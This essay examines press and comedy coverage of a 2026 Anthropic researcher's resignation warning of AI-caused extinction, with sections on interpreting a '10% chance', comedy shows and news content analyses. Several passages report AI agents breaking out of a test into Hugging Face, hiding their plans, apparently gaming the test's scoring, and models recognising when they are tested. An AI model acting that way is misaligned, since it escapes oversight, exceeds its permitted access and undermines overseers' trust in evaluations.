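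Reporters confused views with people or accounts. The Associated Press (AP) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Lichtenberg cited "over 100 million accounts on X" as evidence that the public was now open to talk of an AI apocalypse, although a view shows only that somebody saw the post, and they may not have taken it seriously.

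Still, the contrast with earlier resignations was large. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million.

paddo thinks the difference lay in the replies. One man's resignation is one man's claim, but Hubinger's endorsement turned it into something closer to a disclosure. Lichtenberg stresses timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in early 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development.

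Lichtenberg also raises a less flattering possibility, the "availability cascade" that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one. Nobody has shown which of these explanations is right, and they are compatible. But the possibility of a cascade is a good reason not to treat the view count as evidence for what Coxon said.

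### From X to Newsnight and Fox

Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this was an ordinary embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time, and that seems likely. If so, Coxon planned his publicity. Readers were entitled to know that, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

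AP reported the resignation on 9 September, and MPR News carried the first version of the report as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That night on the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and she answered, "Wow. Oh my god" (Ball, 2026, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

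By 10 September Coxon had spoken to WIRED. Gonzales (2026) summarised the interview for eWeek readers in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, under the phrase "Crunch Time for Humanity". The National ran Bloomberg's report in the Gulf as *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). Gizmodo was already mocking his media tour in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence. The New York Times ran audio coverage of Coxon, and National Public Radio (NPR) examined the warnings on 15 September. Coxon appeared on Fox News later in the month. He was also a guest on The Daily Show.

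### The same four questions for each report

Readers can judge this coverage by whether each report explained how AI might kill people, quoted anyone who disagreed, checked the speaker's position and mentioned harm that AI is already doing. AP updated its story overnight, and Fortune published the new version as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), so comparing the two versions also shows what AP's journalists thought was missing from the first.

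| Report | Mechanism | Dissenter | Speaker's position | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 9 September (MPR News) | None | None | Repeats his statement that he spent three years at the two companies | Break-ins by AI models that summer |
| AP, 10 September (Huamani) | None | Unnamed sceptics, in one clause | The same, plus his denial of a marketing stunt | The same break-ins |
| Axios, 9 September (Mills) | Partial: competition leads to skipped oversight, and models notice tests | None | Four months at Anthropic; details of his shares in both companies | Recent cyber incidents |
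| Fortune, 10 September (Lichtenberg) | None | None on the danger itself | Notes that more senior people had said the same | Data centres and electricity prices |

AP quoted Coxon's forecast of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire power and resources. It did not explain why such systems would then kill everyone, the step a newcomer would find hardest to believe. AP put the forecast near a paragraph on models that had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems, including the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in in July. The break-ins were real and relevant, but they were hacking, and a reader could easily think they showed more about extinction than they did.

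Mills got more detail on the mechanism. Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race will cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process", and that models now recognise when someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This explains how a company might lose control of a system without noticing, but again not how that would lead to deaths.

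None of the four reports quotes a named person who thinks the danger is exaggerated. In its update, AP added Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who planned a bill to pause AI development. It also added half a sentence on sceptics, who see such warnings as a way for companies to make their products seem all-powerful.

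Axios was the only one of the four to check Coxon's position properly. He had been at Anthropic for four months, which some other outlets garbled. Fortune's headline on the AP story referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", though he spent most of those years at OpenAI. The phrase "what he saw" is also doubtful, because Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough had prompted him and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead, though he worried that it would. Axios reported that much more modest answer, but a few paragraphs later it ended by placing him among people warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it".

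The reports that best explained the issue and covered dissent came later. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), published a week after the posts, NPR asked whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how.

On 27 September CBS's *Sunday Morning* broadcast an item published online as CBS News' *AI risks* (2026). The correspondent, David Pogue, talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, Hinton and the AI researcher Alex Turner about the risks of AI teaching itself to become smarter and about alarms over AI "going rogue". He also discussed whether to take the recent declarations seriously with Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme who has long been sceptical that AI will cause human extinction.

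CBS explained how the danger could arise and included a named, well-qualified sceptic in the same item, which AP and Axios had not managed. It featured three people who fear the danger and only one sceptic, but the difference in what they were asked matters more than the numbers. By CBS's own description, Pogue discussed how the danger would work with the people who fear it, and asked the sceptic whether to believe them. Journalists covering self-improving AI ought to ask both sides the same technical question, which is why the improvement would continue or stall.

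### A small fortune and conscious software

Bode published the angriest criticism on 24 September. He wrote that the coverage rested on baseless remarks by chief executives and the "vibes" of a man who had barely had time to learn the layout of Anthropic's toilets. Bode was right that Coxon had been there for four months. Coxon told Axios that he left two months short of the six months staff must work before they can keep their shares, although paddo, citing the Daily Caller, says he joined only in July.

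Bode also wrote that Coxon spoke up after he had "made a small fortune". Coxon got no Anthropic shares, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still holds equity in OpenAI. Neither Bode nor Axios gives its value, so he may well have a small fortune. Axios's reporting does undermine the suggestion that he cashed in before leaving Anthropic. The Axios headline described him as having given up "his equity", which is a little generous because the shares weren't yet his. A complete account would mention his OpenAI stake, since he was accusing that company of recklessness and his warning might raise or lower its value.

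The reports do not support the more serious charge, that the press told the public that software had gained "human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone. AP wrote that some people working on AI "believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade". Gonzales reported that increasingly capable systems could become extraordinarily dangerous if developers fail to solve basic safety problems. In India, Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reported his warning that the companies "may not know how to control what comes next". These are all qualified statements about the future, and none of them mentions awareness, which a system would not need in order to be dangerous in this way.

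Some of the language came closer to what Bode describes. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) promoted Coxon's remark that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. CBS News' explainer *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) led with a claim about how near the danger was. When Coxon told Axios that models "know when they're being tested", an inattentive reader might have thought he meant that they have an inner life. But Bode accuses the press of stating a falsehood, which is a different fault from publishing headlines that encourage a misreading.

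His phrase "zero evidence" is only partly right. Coxon offered no evidence that AI will kill everyone, beyond the general pace of progress and the summer's incidents, but he did give direct testimony that people in the industry fear it will, and several of them then confirmed this under their own names.

Bode also objects to Coxon's appearance on Fox News, where Coxon praised President Trump as a possible dealmaker with China and agreed with him that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode calls this climate denial, but a person can accept global warming and still think the most extreme scenarios are exaggerated. Coxon was asking the public to take an AI catastrophe seriously on the word of worried specialists, so an interviewer could reasonably have asked why he trusted them more than climate specialists.

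Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* had earlier attacked a different sentence, Coxon's claim that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", by pointing to greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. It was one of the few early reports to check a statement of Coxon's instead of just relaying it. Bode made his comparison with pollution and harm to workers, and he thinks the doomsday talk distracts the public from them.

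### Do the people who build it know best?

Two Irish Times columnists were unhappy with the episode for different reasons. O'Connell (2026) argued in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for investment. Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers".

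Linehan's complaint fits the first days of coverage well. AP's readers learned that important people were frightened, but not why, or who disagreed. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, complained instead that the warning left the public anxious and with no idea what to do. Journalists were not entirely to blame for the lack of explanation. Researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is, so an honest report could only have explained the disagreement. But a report could have done that as easily on 9 September, when millions of people were looking for an explanation, as on the 15th or the 27th.

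Philip Ball, a science writer, criticised the coverage in the November issue of Prospect, a British magazine. He was dismayed that journalists had done so little to examine where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and said they assumed that the people who make the technology must understand its dangers best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years preparing audiences to respond as Derbyshire did, by promoting an image of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand. He thinks the real dispute is about framing, and that arguing over whether the figure should be 10 percent or 2 percent already concedes too much. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

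The four reports in the table mostly support Ball. None of them discusses whether work on pretraining qualifies someone to forecast human extinction, a question that also involves biology, military power and how governments behave in a crisis. Stanciuc overstated Hubinger's seniority by calling him "a serving executive", which makes him sound like a board member. Ball understated it by calling him a foot soldier, though he leads the team responsible for the problem under discussion.

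Ball is less convincing when he describes the story as one the industry imposed. Coxon had left the industry and was suggesting a ban on its main activity. Insiders were also the best witnesses for part of what he said, since only people at Anthropic could say whether staff there believed that AI might kill everyone and whether the company had a plan.

### What the colleagues confirmed

In defence of the coverage, paddo argues that Coxon's short time at Anthropic hardly matters, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton still worked there when they supported him. Anthropic gave CBS a conventional statement that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, but the company did not stop its head of alignment from writing that it had no plan. That was an odd thing to publicise when, as AP noted, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

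Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened than they admitted was the hardest to check, but it gained some support when Amodei said on CBS that the industry had lied about the risks for too long. Amodei was not a neutral source on his competitors, but Coxon had been accusing Amodei's own company too.

The press was therefore justified in treating the resignation as major news. The colleagues corroborated a report about beliefs and about the state of one company's research, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same employer on similar problems and shared a theory and much of the same information, so their views were not independent. Hinton's "not unreasonable" on *Newsnight* was a fourth opinion.

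They did not confirm the date either. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which most readers would take to mean about 2030. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, but then gave a figure for the next ten years, ending in 2036.

### What a "10% chance" of extinction means

Coverage soon stopped distinguishing between the two periods. paddo quoted Hubinger accurately in the body of the post but changed his estimate to "over 10% this decade" in the summary. On 21 September, The Irish Times published a wry opinion column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), about whether it was still worth investing in a pension. Its standfirst gave the odds of humans still existing by 2030 as "almost 90 per cent".

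If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would be about 1 percent a year and about 4 percent over the first four years (1 − 0.9^0.4), well under half the figure in the headline. Hubinger's actual estimate for 2030 is unknown, because he did not say how he spreads the risk over time, and he may think it is concentrated near the beginning or end of the period. He also said "greater than" 10 percent, which sets a minimum but no maximum.

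A bigger problem is that Hubinger's figure can't be checked against past cases. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, anyone can look back at the days on which she said so and see whether it rained on about one in ten. There is no such record for civilisations that built superintelligence. Hubinger was giving his own degree of belief, as he indicated by writing "I personally think". Such a judgement can be well informed, but another expert with the same evidence can reach a very different one without either having made a mistake in the arithmetic.

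A reporter can make the number more useful by asking what went into it. In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance of superintelligence by 2036, then a 50 percent chance that it has dangerous goals, a 50 percent chance that safeguards fail if it does, and a 50 percent chance that the failure kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. Someone who puts the first step at 20 percent but agrees on the rest gets 2.5 percent. Two people's estimates of the risk of extinction can therefore differ fourfold even if they disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

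Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns against doing such calculations carelessly. The uncertainties may be linked, since the same cause could make several safeguards fail, so each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. He also insists on a clearly defined event, since evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction. Lichtenberg's article puts Hubinger's figure for extinction beside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for "AI-driven catastrophe", and a hurried reader could easily mistake them for estimates of the same event.

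Hubinger is considerably more worried than AI researchers who gave similar odds in a 2023 survey. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers and published the results in 2025. David Wallace-Wells drew on this survey when he wrote in the Times that between a third and a half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something as bad. Hubinger also put the chance at 10 percent or more, but he meant everyone's death within a much shorter time, while the researchers were answering about long-term outcomes and a wider category of disaster.

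The survey is also a collection of judgements, not a measured rate of extinction, as Davila Montenegro stresses. Asking more people shows how widespread a worry is and how much they disagree, but it does not make up for the missing track record. Experts in building AI may also have no special skill in forecasting its effects.

Davila Montenegro asks editors to keep qualifying words in headlines and to explain in the opening paragraphs what sort of evidence supports an alarming claim. Editors should also say whether a probability is someone's judgement or comes from a specified model, and disclose the speaker's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity. An accurate headline can still be alarming, for example "Anthropic's head of alignment thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036". It keeps "more than", uses "thinks" to show that the number is one man's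 opinion, and gives the right year, where the pension column had 2030. The next sentence could say that the number is his personal estimate, that many AI researchers also see a serious risk over a longer period, and that others consider the whole scenario far-fetched.

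## How have comedy news programmes treated AI risk?

In June 2014, Stephen Hawking gave the comedian John Oliver much the same warning he gave the BBC six months later, that AI could end the human race. Oliver had recently started *Last Week Tonight*, a weekly programme on the American channel HBO that mixes jokes with long reports on a single subject. Hawking was his guest in a series of interviews with eminent thinkers, according to Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver*.

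Oliver quoted an article in which Hawking had called the creation of AI potentially "the biggest event in human history" and possibly the last. Raw Story's *Stephen Hawking explains killer robots to John Oliver* (2014) reports that Oliver asked whether this was "a scientific argument or a pitch for an amazing movie". Hawking replied that AI "could design improvements to itself and outsmart us all". When Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, Hawking said, "You would lose," according to the captions in Amara's *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver (HBO)*.

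Oliver then asked why he couldn't just unplug the robot. Flavorwire's *The Computer Believes It's God* relates Hawking's answer, a story about scientists who build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. "There is now," it replies, and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off. The science fiction writer Fredric Brown had published a version of this joke in 1954. Richard Seymour explained the serious argument in Jacobin, which is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Viewers heard that a famous physicist didn't think unplugging would work, but they didn't hear the reason.

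### The dangers Oliver chose in 2023

Oliver returned to AI on 26 February 2023, ten days after Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot. Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he discussed extinction only briefly. He said some people had already jumped to worrying about "The AI Apocalypse", but that there were "other, more immediate dangers" to talk about, and he spent the rest of the segment on those.

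Many of his examples involved hiring. Amazon had built an experimental tool that learned to favour men and marked down applications containing the word "women's". Another company found that its program's two best predictors of job performance were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Oliver explained that such programs learn what makes a good employee from past decisions, including racist and sexist ones, and reproduce those biases indirectly when programmed to ignore race or sex.

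He also covered false information, cheating at school, job losses and image generators trained on artists' work without consent. One artist had found her private medical photographs in a training database. The segment featured Joy Buolamwini's research on bias in AI (MIT Media Lab, 2023). Buolamwini had found that large collections of training images mostly showed men and people with lighter skin, which she called "pale male data".

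Oliver was most concerned about the "black box" problem, that even the engineers who build a program often can't explain how it reached a result. He gave the example of a program that researchers trained on 130,000 images of skin to recognise cancer. It was much more likely to classify an image as cancerous if it contained a ruler, because doctors tend to photograph malignant growths beside one. "Rulers are malignant," Oliver said. He thought the trouble with AI was that "it's stupid, in ways we can't always predict".

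The segment explained well how things go wrong, and did so better than most of the news reports about extinction that followed. It also came closer to the extinction argument than Oliver acknowledged. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of how AI might kill everyone begins with the same inability to look inside a system. A hiring program that gets around an instruction is a much milder case of a system that passes its makers' tests without doing what they want. Oliver never made the connection. He could have used it to show viewers that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction were partly worried about the same defect, though it would not have shown that catastrophe was likely.

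Oliver was less careful with Roose's chatbot. He repeated its line about wanting to be alive without mentioning that Roose had asked it to describe its "shadow self", and he quoted Roose's claim that it had declared its love "out of nowhere". *Last Week Tonight* relies heavily on other people's journalism, so it can repeat their mistakes. But Oliver did tell viewers that a program that insists it wants to be alive is "just generating text".

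He also told them that all AI then in use was "narrow", able to do only one task or a few related ones. This seems inconsistent with his own examples, in which ChatGPT had written news copy, school essays, knock-knock jokes and a university's letter of condolence. He said some scientists thought general AI was a decade or more away, while others doubted it would ever come.

Oliver wanted the law to force companies to open their programs to scrutiny, and he praised the European Union's plan for strict rules on high-risk uses. A lawyer in one of his clips asked, "why on earth would we trust them to self-regulate AI?" Jon Stewart built a monologue on that question three and a half years later.

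Oliver focused on the same kind of danger in a later segment on chatbots. In *AI Chatbots*, the blogger Jim Nielsen (2026) describes a clip in which a chief executive says he is glad not to be making a "doctor" chatbot, because it would have to be right, while a "friend" only has to entertain. Oliver replied that a company that doesn't wait to solve its product's problems is "launching a product with a shit ton of problems".

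### Jon Stewart before Coxon

Stewart, who presents *The Daily Show* on Comedy Central on Mondays, also began with present-day harms. In April 2024 he broadcast "The False Promises of AI". The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story* describes its montage of executives repeating one another's talking points. The clip was mainly about jobs, and it drew a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip*. His guest that night was Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. Stewart told her that Apple, which had carried his previous programme, would not let him do even the "dumb" AI segment he had just done. Pajiba reports that Apple had also refused to let him interview Khan.

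In October 2025 Stewart interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on his podcast, *The Weekly Show*, and introduced him as "the godfather of AI" (transcript in The Singju Post). In April 2026 Stewart called AI an "existential threat", alongside climate change and the war with Iran. The threat he described was AI "building data centers and sucking up water and electricity and money", according to The Daily Beast's *Jon Stewart Predicts Real 'Existential Threat' of Trump Era*. On his podcast that day, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed AI and the future of work (MIT, 2026). Stewart was using "existential" loosely, to mean very serious. A listener who knew the term from the 2023 statement on extinction could easily have misunderstood him.

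### Claude, Pedro and the Last Supper

By 21 September 2026, thirteen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Jon Stewart was also talking about the risk of human extinction. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* (2026) describes a monologue in which he cited a whistleblower's warning that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Stewart then played clips of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Fox News presenters dismissing complaints about data centres, lost jobs and AI systems that hack other computers. "What if I told you the AI name wasn't Claude but Pedro?" he asked, and showed the same people raging about immigrants taking American jobs and resources.

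The joke works whether or not AI is dangerous, because it targets inconsistency. It also combined extinction, electricity and jobs into one complaint against one set of politicians, whereas critics of the news coverage tend to see these issues as competing for attention. Stewart ended by proposing that President Trump was a malfunctioning AI, citing his slurred speeches and his need for water. A joke about Trump's relationship with his children got the biggest reaction. *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids* (Foutch, 2026) reports that Stewart stopped to remark that the audience had felt bad about it.

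On 29 September Trump received the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed a "morally binding" agreement. On *The Daily Show* the following night, Jordan Klepper compared the meeting to the Last Supper "if everyone there believed they were the Son of God". He took the words "morally binding" as proof that "we're all fucked", a line that Welch (2026) quotes with the expletive censored in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*. With this crude joke, Klepper picked out the most important fact about the agreement, which is that no court could enforce it.

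Stewart discussed the agreement on 5 October. The companies had in effect promised to oversee themselves, and Trump had told reporters that "seriously high-IQ people" would be watching over each other. Stewart replied sarcastically that such people would never have trouble with that, citing the 2008 financial crisis. He wondered whether the industry had given Trump millions of dollars, then pretended that somebody was telling him it had. As background to the joke, Boyle (2026), in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump's Potentially World-Ending Grift*, reports that Elon Musk gave $290 million for the 2024 campaign. Boyle also reports that the White House denied that the president's shares in AI companies create any conflict of interest.

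Stewart asked why everyone couldn't "just fucking slow this down", then played clips of Republicans warning about China. In one, Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. "May I offer a third option: No killer robots," Stewart said. The line was funny but weak as an argument, because it didn't answer people who defend the race with China, who say that America can't choose the third option alone because China would keep building. Coxon and Dario Amodei both take that problem seriously but disagree about what to do.

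The monologue was strongest on the executives. In The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026), Dennis Perkins describes a montage in which the heads of Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia fluently predict the end of poverty, disease and drudgery, then stammer when asked what will happen to people's jobs or to the human species. A reporter can write that a company's promises are more detailed than its plans, but the montage let viewers see it for themselves. However, viewers couldn't see what the editors had cut, and almost anyone who gives enough interviews will stammer in some of them.

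Perkins mentioned a "purported 10 to 25 percent chance" that AI will destroy humanity, but gave no date and did not attribute the estimate to anyone. The closest thing to an explanation of how AI might do this came from a puppet-like cartoon parodying the mascot for Meta's new AI agent. The cartoon danced, asked for power of attorney and, when Stewart resisted, threatened to "infiltrate your water systems and launch missiles".

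### Ten of you? Fifteen?

Coxon was the guest on the same programme, and IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) presented his warning and the monologue as one story. The fullest account of the interview is Austin's *'More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), on the media news site Mediaite.

Stewart asked when Coxon had begun to see the danger in his work. Coxon pointed to an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said they were "a group that worked together of their own accord" on a hack that nobody had told them to carry out. The incident was real and alarming. *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Previty, 2026) adds that the agents reportedly tried to keep their plans secret and worked for about two months before anyone noticed.

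The answer still left several questions. The agents broke out of a test that OpenAI was running of their hacking skills, and METR, an independent evaluator, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That makes the hack look less like a rebellion, but just as much like a loss of control. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, when Coxon was already at Anthropic, so he was probably not an eyewitness. He had also told TIME that no single event made him leave. Previty's version for the gossip site RadarOnline was even more confused, because it described "OpenAI" itself as acting independently.

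Stewart challenged part of the industry's case. He and Coxon debated the good and bad sides of the "utopia" that technology leaders promise, and discussed those leaders' influence. But neither Austin nor Previty reports Stewart asking how a hack of this kind might lead to everyone's death, or why other researchers think it won't. Previty mentions that Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but doesn't report Stewart raising the subject. After a monologue about conflicts of interest, it would have been an obvious question to ask, even if the answer did Coxon no harm.

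At the end Stewart said that he was "dumbstruck" and that "this is more sobering than I imagined it to be". He was shocked because he thought very few people in the industry had spoken out. "Ten of you? Fifteen?" he asked. In fact, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing development, though not all of them had predicted extinction and most hadn't resigned. Stewart's underestimate made Coxon's testimony seem rarer, and perhaps braver, than it was.

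### The comedians who weren't convinced

Other comedians were more critical of the story. Josh Johnson, a stand-up and regular presenter of *The Daily Show*, demanded that somebody explain how AI would kill everyone. The Associated Press and Axios reports on Coxon's resignation had left that out, and a comedian needs no technical knowledge to insist on it. There are answers, such as Kokotajlo's scenario in which machines wait until they control enough of the economy and the army. Viewers may find that scenario far-fetched, but they can at least start to argue with it.

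Adam Conover, known for debunking popular beliefs on television, argued that existential risk was invented to distract people from what AI companies are doing now. But I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, and Stephen Hawking warned John Oliver's viewers about them in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Conover could more plausibly argue that companies have found an old fear useful. Finding out whether it does distract people would require studying audiences and newsrooms rather than the origin of the idea.

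### What a comedy programme can and can't do

Unlike most reporters, comedians are free to say outright that a speaker is motivated by money. News reports about Coxon discussed motive cautiously, while Stewart and Klepper made it their main subject. Motive should be the main subject when companies offer to regulate themselves, but mocking it is much less useful for judging whether a forecast is true.

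The interview at the end of the programme has the opposite problem, because nobody is there to reply to the guest. The host is not a specialist, and the audience has just spent ten minutes laughing at the guest's opponents. Ross Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo had no second guest either, but Douthat arrived with objections and had much more time to press them. Oliver's scripted segments avoid this problem because his staff can check a claim before he makes it, and he can quote a dozen people in twenty minutes. However, the programme alone chooses those people, and in 2023 none of them spoke about extinction, either to warn of it or to dismiss it.

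Researchers have argued for two decades about what audiences take from such programmes. In *The Daily Show Effect* (2006), Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris showed students clips about the candidates in the 2004 presidential election. Those who watched Jon Stewart's jokes from *The Daily Show* came away with lower opinions of both candidates and less trust in the news media. They also felt more confident that they understood politics, though this doesn't mean they knew more. Bruce Hardy and colleagues did find learning in *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (2014), a survey in which people who watched Colbert's programme knew more about campaign finance. Colbert had spent months on the subject and had set up his own fundraising committee to show how the rules worked.

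None of these studies concerns AI. The closest parallel may be an experiment by Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight (2017) on a *Last Week Tonight* segment about climate change, in which Oliver filled his studio with 97 scientists to argue against three doubters. People who watched it became more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists did. The segment reflected a real consensus, whereas AI researchers have no consensus about extinction. If viewers judge expert opinion by who is in the studio, an interview with one frightened insider could mislead them into thinking that AI researchers agree.

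## How much AI coverage is about extinction, and how much of it is hype?

In 2023 John Oliver gave extinction a few sentences in a long segment about hiring software, false information and stolen art. In autumn 2026 Jon Stewart devoted much of two monologues and an interview to extinction. Only content analyses of large samples can show which programme is more typical of the news as a whole.

Extinction was a small part of the news about AI in the years that researchers have studied. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk came up in about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm from AI, or just under 3 percent of the whole sample.

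### Counting extinction in 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car", and found more than 1.2 million links. They kept only links to national English-language news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings site, had rated on a left-right scale, which left 163,314. They couldn't download about three-quarters of those because of paywalls and dead pages.

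The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad. It identified 32,439 and wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm it found in them, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. It then sorted the summaries into categories that the researchers had drawn up.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, agreed almost perfectly, and used the results to check GPT-4o. The model found 95 percent of the summaries they had labelled existential. But of the summaries it labelled existential, the researchers had put a quarter in other categories, so the published share is probably a little too high. The printed instructions to the model also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, in words that nearly repeat the definition of another category. GPT-4o presumably relied on the category's name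 instead of the definition, since it matched the researchers so well.

The table gives the share of the 16,312 articles in which each kind of harm appeared. One article can count towards several rows.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, fraud | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
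| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of these articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Critics who think the environment gets too little attention have a better case, because extinction came up in almost four times as many articles as environmental damage. The sample ends well before the public anger about data centres in 2026, so that gap may have narrowed since.

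In some ways 7 percent overstates the attention extinction received. An article counts even if the reporter mentioned the subject only once, and perhaps even if the reporter did so to dismiss it. Articles that mentioned existential risk averaged 1.4 summaries about it, while the average article had about three summaries of all kinds, which suggests that extinction usually shared space with other worries. The category also includes wars and nuclear launches that might follow if people lost control of AI, not all of which would kill everyone.

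In other ways the figure may understate the coverage critics have in mind. Allaham and colleagues give one number for all 34 months, which would not show any surge in May and June 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning. They also count every article equally, whether it was a cover story or an item almost nobody read. And their search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which must have brought in some articles that had little to do with AI, making the share of the whole sample look smaller.

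The figures varied little by region. Among articles reporting harm, existential risk appeared in 9 percent of those from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent of those from North America. Britain supplied about two-thirds of the European articles.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

The share of AI coverage that is about extinction can be much bigger or smaller depending on how researchers count, even if they read every article correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that they collect 1,000 articles containing the words "artificial intelligence". In 400 of them, the reporter describes at least one risk. Of those 400, 80 mention that AI might end humanity, and 20 of the 80 are mainly about that possibility.

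| Invented example | Share of all 1,000 articles | Share of the 400 that describe a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every article that mentions extinction (80) | 8% | 20% |
| Only articles mainly about extinction (20) | 2% | 5% |

A fifth of reporting on AI's risks mentions human extinction, but only one in fifty of all AI articles is about it. A critic could truthfully cite the first figure and an editor the second without disagreeing about what any article says. The first figure includes articles that only mention extinction, and it is a share of risk coverage rather than of all AI coverage.

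How broadly a category is defined matters as much. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same database and 34-month period to study 12,385 articles reporting harm in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk into seven broad groups. One group, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, 21 percent of the Israeli ones and 14 percent of the Australian ones.

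The 20 percent is not the share of American coverage that concerns AI running out of control, because the group is broader than that. Besides AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, it includes programs that make ordinary mistakes, programs whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. The skin-cancer program in Oliver's segment, which took rulers for a sign of malignancy, would belong here. A terrorist who used AI to design a biological weapon would fall under "malicious actors and misuse", along with students who cheat on essays. None of the seven groups corresponds to extinction, so its share can't be calculated from them.

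### What left-leaning and right-leaning outlets worry about

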